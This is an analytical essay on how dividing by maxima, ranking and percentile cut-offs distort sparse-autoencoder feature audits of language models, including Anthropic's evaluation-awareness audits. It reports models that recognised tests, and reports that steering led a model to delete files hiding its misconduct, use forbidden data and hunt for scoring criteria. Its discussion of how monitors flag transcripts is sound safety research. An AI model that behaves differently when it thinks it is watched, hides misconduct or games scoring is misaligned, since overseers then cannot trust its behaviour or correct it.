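Many displays divide each activation by the largest one in the same text. In the early checkpoint, B's activations on the five-token prompt were 0, 3.0, 0, 2.0 and 0, which scale to 0, 1, 0, 0.67 and 0. In the late checkpoint, they were 0, 4.0, 0, 3.5 and 0, which scale to 0, 1, 0, 0.88 and 0. The peak grew by a third, but its scaled value is 1 in both checkpoints.

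Image-classifier researchers met this problem earlier with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly the classifier's output depends on it. Software often divides each map by its own maximum before drawing it. If the largest value is 0.9 in one image and 0.009 in another, both maps have a fully bright pixel, and a viewer can't see that one maximum is a hundred times smaller.

| Divisor | What remains comparable | What disappears |
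|---|---|---|
| The feature's own maximum on a corpus | Activations of one feature in different texts | Which of two features is stronger |
| The largest score in the list | Features within that list | Whether the scores in the list are large or small |
| The largest activation in one text | Tokens within that text | Whether the feature is strong in the text at all |

### The example rescored

Dividing each feature's mean activations by its own corpus maximum reorders the invented example completely.

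| Feature | Corpus maximum | Early mean ÷ maximum | Late mean ÷ maximum | Normalized change | Raw change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (concealment) | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.20 | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| B (fictional content) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| A (formatting) | 40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 | +0.80 |
| D (refusal) | 20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 | +0.40 |

C now ranks first, although its raw change is the smallest of the four. A's maximum is 160 times C's, so the division raises C's score 160-fold relative to A's. A and D tie, although A's raw change is twice D's.

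The table uses the same maximum for both checkpoints. If the auditor measured a new maximum for each one, C's lead could disappear too. Suppose training multiplied all of C's activations by five, raising its mean from 0.01 to 0.05 and its maximum from 0.25 to 1.25. The normalized score would be 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04 before and 0.05 ÷ 1.25 = 0.04 after, so the auditor would see no change.

### A unit that depends on the corpus

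A maximum tends to rise as the auditor looks at more text. To see how fast, suppose a feature's activations follow an exponential distribution with mean t, so that the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x/t). For n independent tokens, the expected maximum is

t(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ t(ln n + 0.577)

Every tenfold increase in the corpus therefore adds about 2.3t. The table applies the formula to several corpus sizes, including three from published work. Neuronpedia is a public website with a dashboard page for each of many features. According to the site, a dashboard for Gemma 2 2B is based on 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. Its dashboard for a feature in the small model Pythia-70M is based on twice as many tokens. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) takes each feature's maximum over 17.5 million tokens.

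| Tokens | Expected maximum | Normalized score of an activation of 3t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14.4t | 0.21 |
| 2.1 million | 15.1t | 0.20 |
| 4.2 million | 15.8t | 0.19 |
| 17.5 million | 17.3t | 0.17 |
| 100 million | 19.0t | 0.16 |

When the corpus grows from a million to a hundred million tokens, the score falls by about a quarter, even though the model and the activation stay the same. Rare features lose more, so a larger corpus can reverse the order of two features. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand has only 1,000 nonzero activations in a million tokens and 100,000 in a hundred million. Its expected maximum rises from 7.5t to 12.1t, so its normalized scores fall by 38%.

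Real activations don't follow this distribution exactly, and neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the figures are only rough estimates of the effect's size. The effect is larger if the distribution has a heavier tail. For example, if the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x⁴, a corpus 100 times larger roughly triples the maximum.

A single odd token can change a feature's maximum as much as a hundredfold change in corpus size can. If B reached 50 at one garbled token, its maximum would rise from 10 to 50 and its normalized change would fall from 0.05 to 0.01, moving it from second place to last. Such values are likely at the start of a text. Templeton and colleagues found that several features fired strongly on the token that marks the start of a sequence, and had to ignore those features to see which ones responded to the content. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in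 Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) discarded activations on that token for Google's Gemma models because they had heard that the SAEs weren't trained on it. A feature's maximum may therefore be very different depending on whether the start token is included.

Some models also have a few extremely large entries in their activation lists, called massive activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B are 30 to 40. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, which each SAE training run rebuilds from a different set of features. Those features dominate rankings of importance, and on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in a separate run. Delisle and Tan didn't study max-normalization,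 but a feature that helps rebuild such a direction would probably reach its maximum on the few tokens where massive activations occur.

A feature's maximum depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. C's maximum of 0.25 comes from general text. If the auditor added court records of fraud and C reached 1.0 on them, its normalized change would drop from 0.16 to 0.04 and B would lead. Paulo and colleagues found that, in an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated on ten million tokens of a web corpus cut into 256-token pieces. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAE, only 5% never activated. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1% even with short pieces. A feature that never activates has a maximum of zero, so its normalized score is undefined, and the maximum of a feature with only a handful of activations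 is a poor guide to its range.

### Dashboards and shaded text

Most people who inspect features see colours before they see numbers. In the transcripts that Templeton and colleagues publish, a white background marks tokens with no activation and orange marks those with the strongest. If full orange stands for a feature's own maximum, a token where C activates at 0.25 looks the same as one where A activates at 40. The shading is a good guide to which words a feature responds to, but readers can easily mistake a page full of orange for a sign of a strong feature.

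Readers can recover the scale from Neuronpedia's dashboards. According to Shu and colleagues, each dashboard includes a histogram of the feature's nonzero activations, with the values marked on the axis, next to the highlighted texts.

Highlighting often uses a cut-off too. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* counts a feature as active only at or above 20% of its own maximum, because maxima vary widely between features. In the invented example, this sets the threshold at 8.0 for A and 0.05 for C, so A counts as inactive at 7.9 while C counts as active at 0.05.

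A 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI describes a threshold set relative to the largest activation in the example text, and in one application the threshold is 70%. On B's five-token prompt, a 70% threshold highlights one token in the early checkpoint, where 2.0 is less than 70% of 3.0, and two in the late checkpoint, where 3.5 is more than 70% of 4.0. Adding a sentence in which B reached 10 would remove both of the late checkpoint's highlights, even though B's activations on the original tokens would be the same.

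### The 0 to 10 scale in automated explanations

Max-normalization also entered interpretability through the use of language models to label features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain a neuron from texts and the neuron's activation at each token. A model then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The activations were scaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 as the neuron's maximum.

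*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) adapts the procedure to SAEs. Its authors measured each feature on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest values. On such a scale, one step equals an activation of 4.0 for A and 0.025 for C. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns an activation of 1.9 on A into 0 and C's maximum into 10, even though the activation on A is more than seven times as large.

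Losing the absolute scale hardly matters for writing a label, because the label depends on which words activate the feature most. The explanation score is a correlation, so it doesn't change when all the activations are multiplied by a constant. A very weak feature can therefore be well explained, and an auditor can't use the explanation score to judge a feature's strength.

Newer methods rely less on the scale. Paulo and colleagues show the explaining model ordinary text with the active tokens marked, and list the strengths afterwards. They mostly test whether the explanation lets a model tell activating text from other text, a yes-or-no question that ignores strength. They argue that a feature is inactive on so many tokens that knowing when it is active captures most of its variation. The older approach is still in use. Neuronpedia offers a modified version of the 2023 method, with changes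 from May 2025, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) includes activation prediction among the four scores it examines.

Their results give reason to distrust rankings built on these scores. When they drew a new random set of example texts from the same corpus, on three of the four scores the ten best-explained features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the problem.

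### Steering in multiples of the maximum

Steering experiments often set a feature's activation to a multiple of its maximum. Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature (held its activation fixed) at 10 times its maximum, which made the model identify itself as the bridge. They clamped a feature about transit infrastructure at 5 times its maximum. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* plots results for factors from −5 to 5.

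A factor of 10 would mean an activation of 400 for A and 2.5 for C. In a model whose activation lists have a typical length of 64, the intervention on A would be about six times as long as a typical list, and the one on C about 4% of its length. If only the intervention on A changed the model's behaviour, the auditor couldn't conclude that formatting matters more than concealment.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the source of the maximum matters. The benchmark compares methods for making a model write about a chosen concept and sets the strength of each intervention to a factor times a maximum activation. The maximum came from Neuronpedia for SAE features and from the benchmark's own evaluation data for the other methods. When Wu and colleagues recalculated the SAE maxima on their own data, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 2, and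 most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

This is reassuring for steering but is weak evidence about ranking. Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors for every concept and kept the best, so a maximum that was 25% too high would mostly change which factor they chose. An auditor who ranks features by normalized score has no similar step to correct the error. Wu and colleagues also note that the best factor varies by concept, so equal multiples of the maximum don't have equal effects. The low scores for SAEs may have more to do with the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought SAEs close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, by selecting and labelling the features with supervision.

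Other units avoid the maximum altogether. By default, Neuronpedia's *Steering* tool adds a chosen strength times the feature's vector, in raw units. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each intervention to the activation list h at the current token:

h + α‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the list h as a vector, v is a vector of length 1, and α runs from 0 to 1. In any layer or model, an α of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as h. Paulo and colleagues instead define strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's output probabilities. No convention has become standard, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning.

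### What a feature's own range is good for

The best argument for dividing by a feature's own maximum is that an auditor can't tell from raw size whether a value is unusual for that feature. An activation of 0.2 is 80% of the highest value recorded for C and 0.5% of the highest for A. An auditor who wants to find the passages where the concealment feature is close to its peak should use the share of the maximum.

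A feature's label also tends to be more reliable near the top of its range. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text fitted the label for about 1,000 activations of each of four features. Text with strong activations consistently fitted the label, but weaker activations were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The pattern may be less clear for other features, because the researchers chose these four for their simple interpretations. Still, it gives an auditor a reason to check where an activation falls in the feature's range before trusting the label.

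Scaling is harmless when each feature is compared only with itself. Wu and colleagues rescale each concept's detection scores to run from 0 to 1, then measure how often a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Rescaling doesn't change which text scores higher. Shu and colleagues describe a method that trims an example text to the words a feature needs while keeping at least half of the original activation. The feature's unit cancels out when the two activations are compared as a ratio.

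A change in share measures movement within a feature's range, not the feature's strength. Ranking by it may still help find features that have moved far relative to their own maximums, and an auditor worried about concealment might well want to read C first. But the list should then be labeled as a ranking of movement within each feature's range.

Even for that purpose, the maximum is a poor measure of range. In the exponential example, the maximum over a million tokens has a standard deviation of about 9% of its expected value. For the mean, the figure is 0.1%, and the mean doesn't grow with the corpus. Dividing by a feature's mean nonzero activation, or by a high percentile, would give a steadier unit.

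### Evidence on how much the ranking changes

A direct test would rank the same real features by raw score and by max-normalized score, then check which ranking puts more features that affect the model's behaviour near the top. No such comparison appears to have been published, though a few studies have compared other normalized scores with unnormalized ones.

*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) examines SAE features in a model of patients' disease histories. For each feature, it scores how well a simple rule predicts when the feature is active, giving more weight to stronger activations. Dividing the weights by the feature's mean nonzero activation left the order of 7,167 features almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.985, but the scores of about 680 features (9.5%) changed by more than 0.10. The score can't exceed 1, whatever units the activations are in, so it has much less room to change than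 a raw activation does.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares scores for how features interact with the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. It normalizes each decoder vector separately and finds that the resulting scores have average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 with the unnormalized scores in Gemma 2 9B. A high correlation is expected if the decoder vectors already have similar lengths, but corpus maxima can differ far more than that. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) plots how each feature's activation is spread over the model's layers, as shares of the feature's total. It acknowledges that this discards relative magnitudes and reports that the plots look similar without the scaling, but it is comparing the patterns in the plots rather than the order in which features rank.

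High rank correlations are also weak evidence about the top of a list, which is the only part an auditor reads. In a ranking of 7,167 features, moving the top ten to the very bottom and leaving the rest in order still gives a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original. Two scales could therefore have correlations like those in *TRAIL-UKB* and still give an auditor entirely different features to read.

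## What does a top-ten list or a percentile threshold leave out?

Ranking features by score avoids the problem of choosing a divisor, because any increasing transformation of the scores leaves their order unchanged. This helps when researchers trust the order of the scores more than the distances between them. But ranks leave out those distances and the overall size of the scores.

### One list from three different results

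Ranks limit the damage from a faulty measurement. Suppose an error turns feature A's raw change from +0.80 into +80. If the auditor divides every change by the largest one, feature B's score drops from 0.63 to 0.006, and every feature except A seems to have barely changed. The ranked list stays the same. In general, an error in one feature's score can move any other feature by at most one place.

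But very different results can produce the same list. The table compares the raw changes in the invented example with two other invented sets of changes.

| Feature | Original example | One dominant change | Almost no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (formatting) | +0.80 | +8.00 | +0.0008 |
| B (fictional content) | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.0005 |
| D (refusal) | +0.40 | +0.49 | +0.0004 |
| C (concealment) | +0.04 | +0.48 | +0.00004 |

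All three columns give the order A, B, D, C. In the column with one dominant change, an auditor should study A and treat the other three as practically tied. In the column with almost no change, there may be nothing worth studying, even though A ranks first. Sorting always produces a top ten, even when the differences are all noise, and chance alone can make a few features stand out in a dictionary of a million.

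A feature's position also depends on how the other features moved. Suppose B rises by 0.50 on a set of emails and no other feature rises by more than 0.30, so B ranks first. On a set of code samples, B rises by 0.90 but four formatting features rise by more than 1.00, so B ranks fifth. Someone who saw only the positions would probably conclude that B rose more on the emails, although it rose almost twice as much on the code.

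Percentiles have a similar weakness, because they depend on how many features are on the list. Ten features are the top 0.06% of a dictionary of 16,000, but the top 0.00008% of the 12 million live features in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained. If an auditor also lists that SAE's dead features, which make up 65% of its dictionary, a feature of median strength among live features moves from the 50th percentile to the 82nd.

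### The lists from the Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes six top-ten lists that rank features by how much their average activation rose between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. The lists don't give the size of each increase. One feature is numbered 1016802, so the dictionary probably contains more than a million features, and a list of ten would cover less than 0.001% of them.

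Four of the six datasets test for misaligned behaviour. One, the synthetic honeypots, contains invented scenarios that tempt the model to act unethically in its own interest, for example by falsifying records. The other three involve blackmail, sabotage of research and financial crimes. The table shows the ranks of seven features, with a dash where a feature was outside the top ten.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
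|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual/NSFW roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Colons after JSON field names in schemas | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful "how to" instruction requests | 5 | – | – | 2 |

"Fake or suspicious content" is the only feature in all four top tens. This is very unlikely to be chance, because if the lists were independent random draws from a million features, the probability of even one feature appearing on all four would be about one in 100 trillion. But the lists aren't independent, since they compare the same two snapshots on similar kinds of scenario. A general change in how the model processes long, structured prompts could put the same feature on several lists, which may be why the feature for JSON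 colons appears on three.

Anthropic picked the first four features in the table for steering. They occupy ten of the 40 places on the misalignment lists. "Sexual/NSFW roleplay" occupies three, including first place for financial crimes, but the researchers didn't test it with steering. Perhaps it responds to role-play in general, which would fit with the features for fiction, but its rank can't show whether it does. The ranking supplied a short list, and the researchers chose which features to pursue mainly by reading the labels.

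The positions also don't show on which dataset a feature rose most. "Fake or suspicious content" ranks first on the honeypots and fifth on blackmail, but it may still have risen more on blackmail. The card's chart of average activations shows this for only the four chosen features. So a reader can't tell whether "Fake or suspicious content" was far ahead of the second-place feature on the honeypots, "AI refusal and cautious response language", or almost level with it.

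A list of increases also leaves out every feature that fell. Anthropic ranked the decreases separately. On the honeypots and similar tests, the most notable included a feature for harmful AI personas that sound mystical and another for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) that describe misaligned AIs. The researchers saw this as a sign of real improvement in alignment. An auditor who read only the lists of increases would see the growing signs of test recognition but miss this more favourable evidence.

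### What the controls add

Anthropic included two datasets largely as controls, one of random pretraining documents and one of generic chat questions written by a language model. On the pretraining documents, feature activations changed very little. Sorting the features by how much they changed would still have produced ten with plausible labels, and without magnitudes that list would have looked as important as the one for the honeypots. Instead of such a list, the card reports that the change was minimal, which is more informative.

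On the chat questions, the changes were large but mostly in features related to formatting. The feature that rose most responds to the beginning of a user's message, and the next responds to the colon after "Human" at the start of a conversation. The top-ranked feature on this control dataset could therefore have changed more than the top-ranked feature on the honeypots.

None of the four chosen features appears in the top ten for the chat questions, but this doesn't show that they rose only when the model faced a suspicious scenario. Formatting features changed so much on chat that a feature for fake content could have risen as much there as it did on the honeypots and still have missed the top ten. The chart of averages includes the control datasets, so readers can use it to check whether the four chosen features also rose there. The published results don't include enough to check this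 for the other features on the misalignment lists.

The lists do seem to reflect real changes in the model. On a test of sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts), several features for explanation and factual content rose. In separate behavioural tests, the final model was less sycophantic.

### Testing the listed features by steering

A high rank doesn't show that a feature affects what the model does. Anthropic tested for such effects with steering experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. On 100 honeypot prompts, Sonnet 4.5 said it seemed to be in a test more than 80% of the time, and it never took a misaligned action. The researchers wanted to know whether it would still behave well if it were less aware of the test.

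The researchers inhibited 14 vectors, one at a time, by steering the model in the opposite direction at every token. Four were the decoder vectors of the chosen features. Six belonged to other SAE features found by different methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model mentioned being tested. The remaining four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one of these, the researchers subtracted the model's activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from its activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario".

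Inhibiting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests significantly less often. Some also caused misaligned actions, at rates of up to 8–9%, though most caused them at rates of 1–5% or not at all. In one example, after the researchers inhibited a vector for being in a test, the model deleted files that would have revealed its misconduct. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same vector length. These reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions.

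The control is needed because any sufficiently strong intervention might disrupt the model's behaviour. Disruption is unlikely to explain the largest effects, given the gap between 8–9% and zero. The smaller effects are less certain, since a rate of 1% is only one prompt in 100, and a vector with a true rate of 3% would produce no misaligned actions in 100 prompts about 5% of the time. The control is also a better match for the SAE features than for the contrast vectors, because Anthropic gave all the SAE vectors the same length but multiplied the contrast vectors by a constant, so their lengths varied.

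The effect depended heavily on the dataset.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The "fake or suspicious content" feature ranked first on both the honeypots and research sabotage, but inhibition had a smaller effect on research sabotage. On financial crimes, where it ranked third, inhibition caused no misaligned actions. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios, so Sonnet 4.5 behaved better even with its evaluation awareness inhibited.

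Anthropic also ran longer tests in which another model played the user and improvised the scenario. Across 50 of these scenarios, inhibiting "Fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one scenario, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Without steering, it had refused to use the data. These tests support the choice of that feature more directly than the honeypot results, where the published maximum is for the most effective of 14 vectors.

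Later audits suggest that random SAE features may be too lenient a control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares evaluation-awareness vectors with vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. The unrelated vectors also increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of testing, though generally by less. At the strength used, steering noticeably degraded the model's answers. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used a tenth of that strength without noticeable degradation, but the effects of one of its three awareness vectors were no larger than the noise among the controls. These experiments show that steering with unrelated vectors can shift the same measures, but they don't overturn the Sonnet 4.5 result, because they used different models and steered at all layers.

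The experiments also don't test the ranking itself. Testing it would require steering with features at many ranks, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and checking whether higher-ranked features change the output more. The natural comparison for "Fake or suspicious content" would be other features from the same top ten, such as the one for JSON colons. Random features from a large dictionary are a weaker comparison, because most of them are unrelated to the prompts.

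Steering doesn't measure the effect of a feature's increase during training either. The SAE vectors all had the same length, however much each feature had risen, and the researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error to get visible effects without ruining the model's answers. The intervention may therefore have been much larger than the change that put the feature on the list.

### How well the features predict behaviour

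Anthropic next checked whether the four chosen features were related to the model's behaviour without steering. The final model mentioned tests too often for this analysis, so the researchers used the earlier snapshot and generated ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. They used the features' average activations to try to predict which of the 1,000 responses mentioned a test and which were misaligned.

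The features distinguished modestly between responses that mentioned a test and those that didn't, perhaps only because they respond to the model's own words about testing. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned behaviour weakly, though better than chance. The predictions were weaker still when the researchers used activations from the prompts alone. They concluded that the features account for only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

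The researchers measured performance with ROC curves, which show how many misaligned responses each possible cut-off would catch and how many acceptable ones it would wrongly flag. An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so the weak result for each single feature can't be due to a poor choice of unit. The researchers also tried summing the four activations. This result depends on the units, because a feature with much larger activations than the others largely determines the sum.

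A feature can be a weak predictor of a model's responses and still have a clear steering effect. If it is strongly active on almost every honeypot prompt, it can affect all the responses but be of little use for telling them apart. Anthropic concluded that the rise of "Fake or suspicious content" was probably partly responsible for the fall in misaligned behaviour during training. The evidence makes this plausible, but the size of the contribution is unknown, because neither a rank nor a steering test at a chosen strength measures it. The ranking helped the researchers find a feature worth testing among perhaps a million, but it gave them no basis for saying that this feature mattered more than those below it, or that training had changed it by a large amount.

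### Percentile thresholds in training monitoring

Auditors also use ranks to decide which transcripts to read. Training may produce far more transcripts than people can review, so an automated system scores each one and flags those above a percentile. The meaning of the number of flags depends on how the auditor sets the cut-off.

If each batch contains 100,000 transcripts and the auditor flags everything above the batch's own 99th percentile, every batch produces 1,000 flags, whatever the model does. The auditor could instead calculate the 99th percentile once, on a calibration set, and use that score as the threshold for all later batches. The table compares the two methods in an invented case where transcripts with the unwanted behaviour always score higher than the rest, and 500 of the calibration set's 100,000 transcripts show the behaviour.

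| Transcripts with the behaviour | Flags, cut-off recalculated for each batch | Unwanted transcripts missed | Flags, cut-off fixed by the calibration set | Unwanted transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | About 500 | 0 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | About 1,500 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 2,500 | 0 |

With the recalculated cut-off, the behaviour can double from 500 transcripts to 1,000 without changing the number of flags. A reviewer who read the flagged transcripts would notice, because the share showing the behaviour would rise from half to all. If the behaviour doubled again, that share would stay the same, and half of the transcripts showing the behaviour would go unread. With the fixed cut-off, the number of flags rises each time but doesn't double, because about 500 ordinary transcripts are always above the cut-off.

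A recalculated cut-off still gives reviewers a constant workload, and it works well if they only want the most suspicious cases in each batch. It isn't suitable for measuring whether a behaviour is becoming more common.

Two of Anthropic's 2026 system cards confirm that the company used a calibration set. During the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the maximum activation of SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It flagged a transcript if the maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to the calibration set, and it used the same rule for Claude Opus 4.8. Neither description of the method specifies what the calibration set contained or whether it stayed the same throughout training. If Anthropic updated the set as the model changed, the cut-off would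 have moved too, and Anthropic would have lost some of the benefit of a fixed one.

After flagging, a Claude-based system grouped the transcripts and removed groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story involving it. People then reviewed the most concerning groups. In one Mythos Preview transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring its work. In another, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model, which had no tool for deleting files, emptied them instead. These cases show that the flags can lead reviewers to behaviour worth examining. Anthropic presents them as individual examples and doesn't report how the flag rate changed during training, so readers can't use the fixed cut-off to follow a trend.

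Even a fixed cut-off can produce more flags when the behaviour hasn't changed. A transcript's maximum activation, like a corpus maximum, tends to rise with the amount of text. If tokens were independent and 1% of transcripts exceeded the cut-off, doubling the length of every transcript would raise the share to almost 2%. A general increase in the size of the model's activations between checkpoints would also push more transcripts over the cut-off. The number of flags also depends on how many features the auditor monitors. If 50 independent features each flagged 1% of transcripts, about 40% of transcripts would be flagged at least once.

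If a feature is so rare that it is active in fewer than 1% of the calibration transcripts, its 99th percentile is zero, so any activation exceeds it. A barely detectable activation would then get the same flag as the strongest one on record.

In a separate analysis of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, Anthropic used a measure that avoids some of these difficulties. The researchers sampled 300 tokens from each transcript so that longer transcripts had no advantage. They scored the tokens on three probes, which are directions they derived from contrasting prompts, and converted the highest score on each probe to a z-score. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the mean of a reference group, here transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding. Unlike a percentile, a z-score preserves distances. Scores of 3 and 6 would both be above the 99th percentile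 of a normal distribution, but 6 is twice as far from the mean.

For the routine monitoring of Mythos 5's training, however, Anthropic describes reviewing the "top-flagged" transcripts but gives no cut-off, so a reader can't tell whether the number of flagged transcripts could rise. The coverage was much wider than before, since the probes ran on every transcript for most of post-training. By September, the method had changed again. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the section on model internals describes an AI investigator that read transcripts already marked as concerning by behavioural monitoring, alongside plain-language descriptions of the model's activations. Each type of behaviour received a rating from one to five for how much the descriptions revealed about the model's motives. The section doesn't mention a percentile threshold.

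A cut-off with a fixed meaning makes models easier to compare. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's evaluation awareness to a specific choice or action. Of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, 43% scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A 99th-percentile cut-off recalculated for each model would have selected 1% of the transcripts in all four cases.

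The comparison is valid only if the judge applied the same standard to all four models and the test scenarios were similar. cheema also argues that the card's confusing wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell how common evaluation awareness is. The published share counts only transcripts that score 6 or more, which leaves out the scores from 2 to 5 that cover weak evidence of awareness and awareness unconnected to the model's behavior. If a new model's transcripts moved from 1 to 5, the published share would not change.

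## How can scoring produce outliers that are not there?

Some scores can put a feature at the top of a list even if it barely changed or didn't change at all. This can happen when a ratio has a denominator near zero, when an auditor searches so many features that some score highly by chance, or when the scores have to add up to a fixed total. Auditors can find many of these false outliers with a null comparison, which applies the same scoring to a case where they know the change is absent.

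### Ratios with small denominators

Dividing the late mean by the early mean is a natural way to measure growth. In the invented example, this ratio is 1.10 for A, 1.50 for B, 5.00 for C and 1.10 for D. C has by far the highest ratio, although its mean activation rose only from 0.01 to 0.05.

C's ratio is correct if the two means are exact, but auditors estimate them from a limited set of prompts. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.007, so it typically misses the true mean by about that much. C's early mean could easily be estimated at 0.003 or 0.017, making its ratio 17 or 2.9. The same errors in A's early mean would only move its ratio between 1.099 and 1.101.

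A feature can rank at the top even if it hasn't changed. Suppose a feature is active on an average of two tokens per 10,000-token sample in both checkpoints, always at the same strength. The number of active tokens in a sample then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Among 10,000 such features, about 1,170 would have no active tokens in the early sample and at least one in the late sample, so their ratio of late to early activity would be infinite. About 140 more would appear to grow at least fivefold. If the features were active on an average of 200 tokens per sample instead, a fivefold rise would almost never happen by chance.

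Enrichment scores have the same weakness. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how researchers decide which findings to accept, defines enrichment as how many times more common a token is among a feature's activations than in the corpus overall. If one in every 100,000 tokens in the corpus is a given token, and it appears twice among a feature's 1,000 activations, its enrichment is 200. A minimum count would guard against scores that depend on one or two occurrences.

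A common remedy is to add a constant c to both terms of the ratio:

(late + c) / (early + c) = 1 + (late − early) / (early + c)

The denominator can then never be smaller than c. The table shows how the choice of c affects the example.

| Feature | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (formatting) | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.099 | 1.089 | 1.007 |
| B (fictional content) | 1.500 | 1.495 | 1.455 | 1.250 | 1.005 |
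| C (concealment) | 5.000 | 3.000 | 1.364 | 1.040 | 1.000 |
| D (refusal) | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.098 | 1.080 | 1.004 |

C ranks first until the constant c reaches about 0.08, B ranks first from there to about 10.7, and A ranks first above that. A very large constant gives the same order as the raw changes. The constant determines how small an activation can be and still have much effect on the ranking, and a sensible choice is a few times the measurement error. The constant also makes the ratio depend on units, so adding 0.1 to every feature makes sense only if they all share the same unit.

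*Robust Differential Abundance Test in Compositional Data* (Wang, 2022) describes the same difficulty in biological statistics. Ratios become unstable when the data contain zeros or measurement errors, and analysts usually don't know which constant to add.

### The highest score among many

Noise can also produce outliers without any division by a small number. An auditor can compare a change with its noise by dividing the change by its standard error, which gives a standard score. If nothing has changed, a single standard score is usually between −2 and 2, but the highest of many scores is much larger. The table gives the expected highest score when the scores are independent and normally distributed.

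| Number of features | Expected highest standard score from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 16,384 | 4.0 |
| 65,536 | 4.3 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 34 million | 5.5 |

Suppose the raw changes in the example have standard errors of 0.40 for A, 0.10 for B and D, and 0.01 for C. The standard scores are then 2.0 for A, 5.0 for B, and 4.0 for C and D. If the auditor had measured only these four features, a score of 4.0 would be strong evidence of a change. If these were the most striking of 65,536 features, only B would exceed the highest score we would expect from noise alone.

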